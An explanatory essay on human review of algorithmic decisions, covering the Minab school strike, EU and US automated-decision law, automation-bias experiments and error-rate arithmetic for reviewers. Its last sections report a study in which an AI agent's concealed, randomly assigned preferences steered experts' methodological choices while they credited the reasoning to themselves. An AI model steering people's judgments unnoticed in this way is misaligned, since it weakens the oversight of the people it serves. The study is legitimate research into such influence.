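Under the law of war, commanders may attack only military targets. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. If they are in doubt about a building that normally has a civilian use, such as a school, they must presume it is civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security notes that these rules also reflect customary law, which binds all states.

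How much checking is feasible depends on the time and means available. A commander whose troops are under fire may have to act on a report that nobody can check. CENTCOM, by contrast, had weeks to prepare, and the school was a fixed building that commercial satellites could photograph. The United States holds that it is enough to believe reasonably and in good faith that a target is lawful, even if the belief turns out to be wrong. A software recommendation can help support such a belief, but relying on it is hard to call reasonable if nobody has established how the system handles outdated entries.

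Breaking these rules is not always a war crime. Just Security argued in March that a mistake based on stale data would fall well short of a war crime under the International Criminal Court's treaty, the Rome Statute, because the statute generally requires intent and knowledge. But in September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by recklessly going ahead with the strike despite knowing of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. Just Security and the mission differ on the facts and on whether recklessness is enough.

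The mission called the attack "indiscriminate" but also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Legally, an attack can be indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military target, so a precise strike on an unverified building might qualify, though this is an unusual use of the term. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's reasoning, although its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict.

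Command responsibility is a separate doctrine, under which commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. According to Just Security, it is unlikely to apply to Minab unless commanders knew of the misclassification or consciously disregarded clear information about it. That standard is harder to meet than the Rome Statute's, under which military commanders can also be liable if they should have known about the crimes. The greater obstacle is that a subordinate must have committed a crime. If every analyst and officer was merely careless, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for, and software can't commit one. This resembles a responsibility gap, but commanders must still answer for their own decision to approve a target.

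Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school.

Much therefore depends on what the people who approved the strike saw on their screens. If they saw warnings about dated intelligence and went ahead, the case that they were reckless is much stronger than if they saw none. This could give commanders an incentive to prefer systems that show fewer warnings, since such systems may protect them legally. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features in their AI tools that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. A court could reasonably treat the failure to request such features as part of the failure to verify.

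### Who has answered for Minab

Under American doctrine, officers develop a target, a military lawyer reviews it, and a commander decides whether to strike it. The Pentagon has not said who filled these roles in the school strike. In October David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said he believed a human had made the final decision.

The Pentagon gave its investigation to a general from outside CENTCOM, whom it has not named. Lawmakers cited by KEYT say the general submitted a first version in April and CENTCOM has held it since. In May, CENTCOM's commander, Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active missile base, according to Al-Monitor (2026). He also said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump, who had first blamed Iran, said on June 24, "I don't think it was us."

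Members of Congress have repeatedly asked for answers. In March, more than 120 Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the strike and the role of AI in choosing targets. In June, senators put a clause in the annual defence bill that would withhold much of his office's travel budget until he handed over unredacted investigations of civilian harm, as AP (2026) reported. The 25 senators who wrote in July set a July 20 deadline for the full report, a public version, a plan to prevent another such strike and a briefing.

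The report was not released by the deadline. In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would come out after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months (Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026)). The Pentagon had still not released it by November 26, according to O'Connor.

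The UN mission did pass judgement, but its findings are not binding, and the White House dismissed them. The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that a government that violates the laws of war must make full reparation, including compensation. That duty falls on the state, so the families' claim does not require an officer to be convicted, but the government must admit what happened or be compelled to. Congress can compel it through subpoenas, and the new Congress that meets in January 2027 could use them to obtain the report.

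## What the law counts as real human review

The law of war requires a commander to verify a target but does not specify how much checking is enough. Laws on loans, jobs and public benefits have had a similar gap. Many depend on whether a person took part in a decision, but lawmakers have only recently begun to define what that person must do.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The company must also give them meaningful information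 about the logic involved.

The word "solely" creates an incentive to add a person who does very little. Suppose a bank's software refuses 10,000 loan applications a year, and a clerk spends five seconds confirming each refusal:

10,000 × 5 seconds = 50,000 seconds ≈ 14 hours

The bank could pay a clerk two days' wages to spend five seconds on each refusal, and claim that none of the refusals was solely automated. The applicants would then lose their rights under Article 22.

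In their joint guidelines on Article 22, Europe's data protection authorities warn companies against fabricating human involvement and expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Courts do not have to follow the guidelines, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown what qualifications those staff had, and considered their part in the decisions little more than symbolic. The drivers had to sue to find this out, and few people refused a loan would do that.

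### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it a poor score for her. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score, but it only outlined its method and kept the details secret. It also argued that any decision was the bank's.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no way to get the score explained, because the bank that made the decision could not explain it, and SCHUFA, which could, claimed to have decided nothing.

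Under this ruling, the test is how much the score affected the decision, even if a bank employee takes the final step. The court did not define "strongly", but it relied on a German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. That rate is easy to measure but, as with the Durham police tool, frequent agreement may only mean that the scores were usually right. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. The scores changed very little if its staff would have refused 95 of the 100 without seeing them, but a great deal if they would have refused only 60. The bank can't tell which is true unless its staff sometimes decide without a score.

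In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. People would keep the right to ask for human intervention afterwards. The bank would have less reason to pay a clerk to click, because it could automate its refusals openly, but more applicants would get a refusal that nobody had reviewed. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve the change before it can take effect.

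### A duty to make reviewers aware

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates both the design of AI systems and the decisions people make with them. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, public benefits and policing. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires developers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of it. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must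 separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

In a 2025 paper, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticised the Act's wording on automation bias. They object that the Act requires only that overseers can be aware of the bias, and sets no standard for how well they must resist it. They add that it puts the duty mainly on the developer, although the deployer controls the overseers' workload and incentives. A regulator would also struggle to prove a violation, because a reviewer may have had good reasons for following a wrong output. They suggest that the technical standards that spell out the Act's requirements should draw on research into how people work with AI.

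The experimental evidence supports their first objection. Most people in one of Vicente and Matute's experiments noticed that the aid made mistakes, but many still followed its errors. A developer could arguably satisfy the wording with a paragraph in the manual. A performance standard might instead require reviewers to catch a certain share of errors planted among their real cases. Legislators could set different figures for different uses, since a single figure would probably not suit both mammograms and job applications, but that difficulty is not a good reason to omit performance measures altogether.

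These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

### Colorado's presumption that the score mattered

In Colorado, as in the SCHUFA case, whether the law applies depends on how much a score influenced a decision, but Colorado requires the deployer to supply the evidence. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, applies to software that "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the decision, for example by ranking or scoring people. The act can therefore apply even when a person makes the final decision.

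The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on November 19. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the text. If software produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. To rebut this, the employer needs evidence that whoever decided independently reviewed substantial information besides the software's output, and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence.

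In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of the test. Under one, an employer could show that the decision-maker had recorded a judgement before seeing the output. The other depended on whether the decision-maker had analysed other information and had the authority and expertise to act on it. The passages Staney quotes are closer to the second version but add time as a factor.

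A judgement recorded before the reviewer sees the score can show whether the score changed the reviewer's mind. Time, authority and other information show only that the reviewer was in a position to disagree. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment had the mammograms in front of them, and the Greek teachers had a list of the correct answers, but wrong suggestions still influenced both groups. An employer could therefore honestly rebut the presumption even when the score had changed the result.

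A successful rebuttal means the act doesn't cover that use of the software, so the applicant gets none of the act's rights. Otherwise, the employer must explain within 30 days of a rejection what part the software played. The applicant can correct inaccurate personal data and ask for "meaningful human review" of the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The act defines such a review in some detail. The reviewer must:

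- have the authority to approve, change or override the decision
- have training in how to conduct the review
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have enough information to understand the software's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind its output
- "not default to the system output"

According to Staney, the adopted rules give the employer 10 days to confirm a request for review and 45 days to complete it, and AI may not assist the reviewer.

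A Cigna doctor signing 50 denials in ten seconds would fail this test just for lacking primary evidence. The last condition comes closer than anything else in these laws to prohibiting automation bias, but it will be hard to enforce, because a long run of upheld rejections does not by itself prove that the reviewer deferred to the machine.

Some of the act's exemptions are also broad. It excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology, so a model like the Dutch one might fall outside it even though the act covers public benefits. It also excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer, but a summary that leaves out an applicant's best job could hurt the applicant as much as a low score.

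Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Staney reports that companies get 60 days to fix a violation and that, in early December, the adopted rules still had to go through formal steps before becoming final. The act and the rules take effect on January 1, 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April over an earlier version of the law. A court order in that case bars the state from enforcing the act and the rules until two weeks after the judge's decision.

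### One job application in two states

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. They apply only when software replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision-maker. Software does not meet that threshold if there is enough "human involvement". According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), this means the reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, analyse it alongside other information relevant to the case, and have the power to make a different decision based on that analysis.

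Suppose a large company is filling the same job in Denver and Los Angeles, and gets 200 applications in each city. Software scores every applicant from 0 to 100. In each city, the recruiter sees the scores and rejects an applicant who scored 41. Whether the rules apply depends on what the recruiter did before rejecting the applicant.

| What the recruiter did | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
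| Interviewed the 20 highest scorers and opened no other files | Covered, because the company has nothing to rebut the presumption with | Covered, because no person considered the applicant |
| Spent 20 seconds on each application with the score in view | Probably covered, because 20 seconds is hard to defend as enough time | Uncertain |
| Studied the applicant's work samples, held an interview and also saw the score | Presumed to be covered, but the company can probably rebut this if it has evidence of the review | Not covered |

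The last row follows an example in Colorado's rules. According to Staney, the presumption applies even to this careful manager, because the manager saw the score while deciding. A manager who simply hired the top name on a ranked list could not rebut the presumption.

The two states differ most in the middle row. A recruiter who spends 20 seconds on each application can get through 200 in 67 minutes, so token review still takes little time. California's test does not mention time. The company could argue that the recruiter understood the score, looked at the application and was free to disagree. A regulator could reply that nobody can analyse a career in 20 seconds. In Colorado, the company would have to prove that the time was reasonable.

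In the first row, where both states' rules apply, the Denver applicant may wait 30 days for an explanation. If she asks for a review the day it arrives and the company takes the full 45 days, she gets an answer 75 days after the rejection. By then someone else may have the job, and the company could argue that reopening the decision would not be commercially reasonable.

The Los Angeles applicant should have received a notice before the company used the software, and he can find out how it processed his data. California also generally requires companies to offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. But Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for software that only assesses a candidate's ability to do the job, if it works and does not unlawfully discriminate. If the company's software qualifies, he may get no appeal. At a smaller company he might not even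 get the notice, because California's rules generally apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million or deal in personal data on a large scale, a threshold Colorado does not have.

### What businesses and consumer groups objected to

Business groups thought Colorado's rules covered too much. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, argued that the threshold for influence was far lower than California's and could disrupt routine business. In October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the draft presumption went beyond the act. The Chamber's objection is not very convincing, because the act itself lists scoring and ranking among the ways software can influence a decision and, according to the Colorado Department of Law's August notice,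 expressly lets the department write presumptions.

The complaint about timing is stronger. The attorney general adopted the rules only six weeks before they take effect, and Crenshaw had asked for at least twelve months. The office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that the promise does not bind anyone later. The office had also published no estimate of compliance costs. The court order has since given companies some of the extra time they wanted, though nobody knows how much.

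EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer and children's organisations asked for stronger rules. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student, was more specific in a comment published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, arguing that people need to know the grounds for a decision before they can challenge it, and that employers should record what their reviewers actually considered.

Colorado's act allows people to correct inaccurate data but not "opinions, predictions, scores". Suppose software marks down an applicant because it treats a two-year gap in her work history as a sign that she is unreliable, when she spent those years caring for her father. The gap is real, so she has no false data to correct, and she can answer the inference only if someone tells her about it. An August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial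 Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have required the employer to disclose both the inference and the data behind it. A record of what the reviewer read would then show whether anyone had considered her explanation.

### Green's case against oversight rules

These laws assume that a reviewer with enough time, training and authority will protect people. Ben Green challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and found two basic problems.

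The first problem is that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. They fail to catch the machine's errors, and they may add their own when they override it. The second problem, which follows from the first, is that a promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, so governments use systems they should have rejected. When such a system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to check it.

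Green proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for that kind of decision at all and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The cabinet approved Robodebt without knowing that government lawyers had warned about it. If the government had been required to justify the scheme publicly, it would have had to explain why an annual income figure was good evidence of fortnightly earnings, and any welfare lawyer could have objected before the first debt notice went out.

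Colorado has moved in the opposite direction. Its 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care, run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their systems. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 act dropped all of these duties and relies mainly on disclosure. The EU's AI Act does require public bodies to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it, but it doesn't require them to seek public approval.

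One reply to Green is that some people do catch errors. The Allegheny County screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they could not see that it was wrong. Under Green's proposal, the county could cite this as evidence that its oversight works. But the county has this evidence only because it was already using the tool when a fault distorted some scores. An agency with a new system would have no such evidence, so the proposal needs some provision for trials.

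Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that catching errors is only one of several reasons to involve a person. A human reviewer can also explain the decision, treat the affected person with respect, or slow down a process that would otherwise run too fast. A benefits claimant may value a hearing even if the official who conducts it corrects few mistakes. This is a fair point about hearings, but it does not apply to the clerk who spends five seconds on each loan, because the applicant never meets the clerk and gets no explanation.

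In an earlier 2023 paper, Laux proposes keeping human overseers but building institutions around them on the assumption that some will be incompetent or have bad motives. That is probably more realistic than replacing them, since written justifications can also become a formality. Cigna's lawyers approved PxDx before the company used it. Green's proposal would not have applied to Cigna anyway, because it concerns governments.

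His claim that oversight makes flawed systems acceptable is plausible but hard to test, because a test requires a case in which an agency would have abandoned a system if it could not have promised a human check. Australia's government removed the human check when it adopted Robodebt, so officials do not always need that reassurance.

### Who pays when the review fails

New EU product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The injured person normally must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to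 be right.

A careless reviewer does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If defective software clears a scan that shows a tumour and the radiologist accepts the result without looking properly, the patient could claim full compensation from the manufacturer. The manufacturer might then try to recover part of it from the hospital. It would probably argue that the software was not defective, because it sold the product for use with a doctor's review and every such product misses some tumours. But courts must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. Because so many experiments have studied automation bias, a manufacturer would find it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen a radiologist deferring to its software.

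These rules cover death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not a lost job, a refused loan or discrimination on its own. They would therefore not help most people harmed by scoring systems. A separate AI liability directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, could have helped some of them by making it easier to prove that someone's fault in building or using an AI system had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so an applicant rejected by biased software in Europe still depends largely on national rules of proof.

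In the United States, existing discrimination law may apply to the company that sells the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring platform. Every company turned him down. He sued Workday in California in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that its customers made the hiring decisions.

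In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's case against Workday go ahead on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. Employers had allegedly handed the job of deciding whom to reject, which their own staff used to do, over to Workday's software. Mobley received one rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after applying, so a recruiter is unlikely to have read his application. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over who choose to join. Workday had told the court that its tools were used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned.

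These rulings decided whether Mobley could pursue his claims, but not whether the software discriminated. Like the SCHUFA judgment, they prevent a company that supplies scores from escaping responsibility because its customer formally makes the decision. But the agency theory is weaker where recruiters actually decide, which gives vendors a reason to insist that every customer keep a person in the loop, even if that person reads nothing. Even a recruiter who reads every application may be influenced by the software's recommendation. In the University of Washington experiment, people who chose the candidates themselves reproduced a moderately biased recommendation almost exactly.

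## When a human reviewer improves on the machine

A person who checks a machine's answers can correct some of its mistakes but can also overturn right answers. For a yes-or-no decision, simple arithmetic shows when checking is worthwhile.

Suppose the machine is wrong in a share *e* of all cases. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct answers. The mistakes that remain are the machine errors the reviewer missed and the new errors the reviewer added:

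final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review therefore reduces errors only if

ed > (1 − e)f

Suppose a machine is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors. If the reviewer also wrongly overrides 1% of the machine's correct answers, the final error rate is 3.95%. If they wrongly override 3%, the error rate is 5.85%, which is worse than the machine alone, because over 10,000 cases the reviewer would correct 200 errors and add 285.

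A better machine leaves the reviewer less room for mistakes. The table assumes that the reviewer still corrects 40% of the machine's errors.

| Machine's error rate | Highest *f* at which review does no harm |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.04% |

In the last row, a reviewer who wrongly overrides more than about one correct answer in 2,500 makes things worse. The assumption is also optimistic, because people get worse at spotting errors as errors become rarer. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

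The formula weights all errors equally. The reviewer who corrects 200 errors and adds 285 is still useful if the corrected errors are, on average, more than about 1.4 times as harmful as the added ones, as when the corrected errors are missed tumours and the added ones are unnecessary scans. The formula also leaves out who bears the new errors, which matters if reviewers override the machine more often for one group, as Kentucky's judges did. And it counts no benefit from a hearing that leaves the decision unchanged.

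### How often doctors override correct answers

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a more general version of this rule and apply it to seven medical studies. In each study, doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The table shows three of the studies, with rates calculated from the paper's counts.

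| | Knee scans | Possible bleeding in bowel videos | Colorectal lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' error rate alone | 24% | 27% | 23% |
| AI's error rate alone (*e*) | 20% | 17% | 27% |
| AI errors corrected (*d*) | 66% | 49% | 42% |
| Correct AI answers overridden (*f*) | 20% | 16% | 5.5% |
| Final error rate | 23% | 22% | 20% |

In three of the seven studies, including the one on colorectal lesions, doctors using the AI did better than both the AI alone and doctors working alone. In all three, doctors working alone were slightly more accurate than the AI.

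Campagner and colleagues call the other four results a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less likely to correct it. Their counts don't fit this explanation well. The radiologists reading knee scans corrected a larger share of the AI's errors than the doctors judging colorectal lesions did. The radiologists performed worse than the AI because they also overrode a fifth of its correct answers.

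In the bleeding study, doctors whose first answer was wrong kept it 63% of the time when the AI was right, while doctors whose first answer was right gave it up only 15% of the time when the AI was wrong. The doctors trusted themselves too much, which is the opposite of automation bias.

### Hundreds of experiments, before and after ChatGPT

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. They compared people working with AI both to people alone and to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Their October 2026 update in *AutoAnalysis* covers 420 papers, all on generative AI, while the original covered mostly older kinds of AI. Both report differences as *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

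| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI tool should look at the first row. The second row matters more to a benefits office thinking of adding a person to check software that already works well.

Results varied widely around the 2024 averages. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises the differences: combining people and AI tended to lower performance in decision tasks and raise it when people were creating something. When people were better than the AI, the combination usually did better than either alone. When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. The update gives no sign that the problem is fading, though the lack of an overall loss in the experiments from 2022 and 2023 might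 have meant that it was.

The update's second row comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers did not test the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination, because it picks the better of two results after the fact, and some of the results it picks were better partly by luck. AI agents did the update's searching, reading and data extraction, and its researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

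Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. A reviewer might therefore contribute more by doing a separate job, such as interviewing the claimant, than by repeating the machine's work. But the experiments differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not explain the better results.

People's skill matters too. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that using a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised people's performance by 16 percentage points, while using the much stronger GPT-4o raised it by 24. The gap between the two models was far larger when they worked alone. The paper attributes good collaboration partly to checking the AI's answers for errors, a skill employers could test for when choosing reviewers.

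### Judging before seeing the advice

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. In their 2021 experiment, 199 people chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in meals. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People in these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who got a suggestion and an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than they helped others.

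The heart-sound trial found no benefit from answering first. The bleeding study suggests a reason, since its doctors also answered first and then stuck to their wrong answers. Committing to an answer can make people keep it despite contrary advice, whether it is right or wrong, so both *d* and *f* rise in the formula.

A reviewer's recorded first answer is still useful evidence of the machine's influence. An employer could ask for one in a random sample of cases to avoid slowing down the others.

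### Explanations that increase deference

Explanations are supposed to help reviewers spot a machine's mistakes. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested this with 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, who screened 48 real proposals for a global health competition. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no AI help, pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, and the same recommendations with a written rationale.

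Evaluators followed recommendations on subjective criteria 12 percentage points more often when GPT-4 gave a rationale, but a rationale made no significant difference on factual criteria. Experts were as susceptible to the rationales as other evaluators. The rationales were only plausible text to accompany the recommendations, not a record of how GPT-4 had reached them.

The effect on decision quality differs somewhat between versions of the paper. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), evaluators did better with AI recommendations than alone, and adding rationales brought no further benefit. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only the recommendations without rationales improved decisions in the newest version. The rationales led evaluators to reject more proposals that an independent expert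 panel would have passed. The panel's opinion is the only measure of who was right, and experts can also be wrong about a new idea.

Other experiments have mostly found that explanations do not make people better at catching errors. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely somewhat more on an AI without making their decisions much more accurate. In an experiment described in McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an AI guessed from biographies whether people were teachers or professors. When the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she", participants suspected bias and so overrode the AI 4.5 points more often, but those overrides were no more accurate than the rest.

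Many people don't read explanations. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports on experiments by Alex Chan in which participants decided which of two borrowers would get a real $10,000 loan. About 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% of those offered an explanation chose to see it. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to avoid the explanation, especially if it might involve race or gender.

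The 2026 meta-analysis seems to contradict these results, since people gained more from AI when its output came with an explanation. One possible reason is that explanations make people agree with the machine more often, and agreeing is usually correct when the machine is usually right. For example, an explanation might cut the share of machine errors that a reviewer corrects from 40% to 20%, and the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides from 3% to 1%. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, the final error rate would then fall from 5.85% to 4.95%. The reviewer would be more accurate overall but worse at catching the machine's mistakes, which is the reviewer's intended role under the law.

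The most promising explanations are ones people can check. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation helps only if it lets the person verify the answer. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites experiments in which people made better decisions after seeing comparable examples. It also cites experiments in which people relied less on wrong answers when they had a source to check or noticed an inconsistency. A benefits office could therefore link each alleged mistake to the payslip offered as evidence.

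### Confidence scores and smaller caseloads

In the trial that planted errors in ChatGPT's output, traffic-light signals showing other models' confidence helped the physicians. An organisation can also use a model's confidence to decide which cases a person should review.

Suppose again that the machine gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, and that 300 of those errors are among the 1,000 cases to which it assigns the lowest confidence. The reviewer corrects 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 3% of correct answers.

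| Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors added | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5.0% |
| All 10,000 | 200 | 285 | 5.85% |
| The 1,000 least certain | 120 | 21 | 4.0% |

Reviewing a tenth of the cases gives the best result here, and it allows ten times as long for each case as reviewing them all. But it depends on the machine assigning low confidence to the cases it is likely to get wrong. Nobody would review the 200 errors it made with high confidence, and a biased label can cause such errors across a whole group.

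*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists a manageable workload among the "known" interventions, but the evidence is weaker than "known" implies. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people noticed automation failures well when that was their only task, and much less well when they had other tasks at the same time. This supports giving reviewers fewer simultaneous duties, but it does not show how many files a caseworker can properly review in a day.

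### Training and planted errors

Training only partly protected the students in the flight simulator, and errors planted in ChatGPT's advice still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course.

Planting errors in live work might help more, because errors become less rare and reviewers learn afterwards what they missed. Airport security agencies already do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. But reviewers who expect more errors may also override more correct answers, and someone must remove the planted errors before they affect a claimant or a patient.

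Planted errors are a practical way to measure *d*. If a reviewer catches 40 of 100 planted errors, *d* is probably between 30% and 50%, provided the planted errors resemble the machine's real ones. Measuring *f* requires a separate check of the reviewer's overrides.

### Experts who adopted an AI's random preferences

All these remedies assume that someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one, but many professional decisions have several defensible answers. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested who makes those decisions when an expert works with an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps. The study comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, the agent they used.

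In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), fifty professional analysts estimated how much an advisory programme had helped a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending the programme. They also made four choices about method, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option an AI agent would favour. The analysts did not know about the coin flips. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

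Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) gives the main result, that the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. Chance alone would give 50%, so the agent's influence on a choice between A and B was

P(choose A | agent favours A) − P(choose A | agent favours B) = 86% − 14% = 72 percentage points

The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a much smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But its four preferences about method alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent seems to have influenced the conclusion mainly through earlier, more technical choices. A supervisor who asked only whether the analyst agreed with the final recommendation would have missed this influence.

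Both options in this study were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The agent also seems to have improved the work. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. The cooperative was fictional, and analysts might resist the agent more if their reputations were at stake. Still, if thousands of analysts use the same model, its preferences could lead them all to the same answer, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

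### What written reasons can prove

When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

An auditor who read the analysts' reasons would have found sound arguments by qualified people and no sign that a coin flip had decided the choice. The analysts were not necessarily hiding anything. Professionals asked to justify a method normally explain its merits, not who suggested it, and the analysts may have been sincerely persuaded.

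People can be influenced without knowing it, even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents valued properties after seeing asking prices that researchers had manipulated. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

This is a problem for rules that treat a written explanation as proof of independent review. Requiring reviewers to explain agreement as well as disagreement would remove the incentive to agree just to avoid paperwork, but it would not show whether the reasons were their own, particularly if the AI can draft them.

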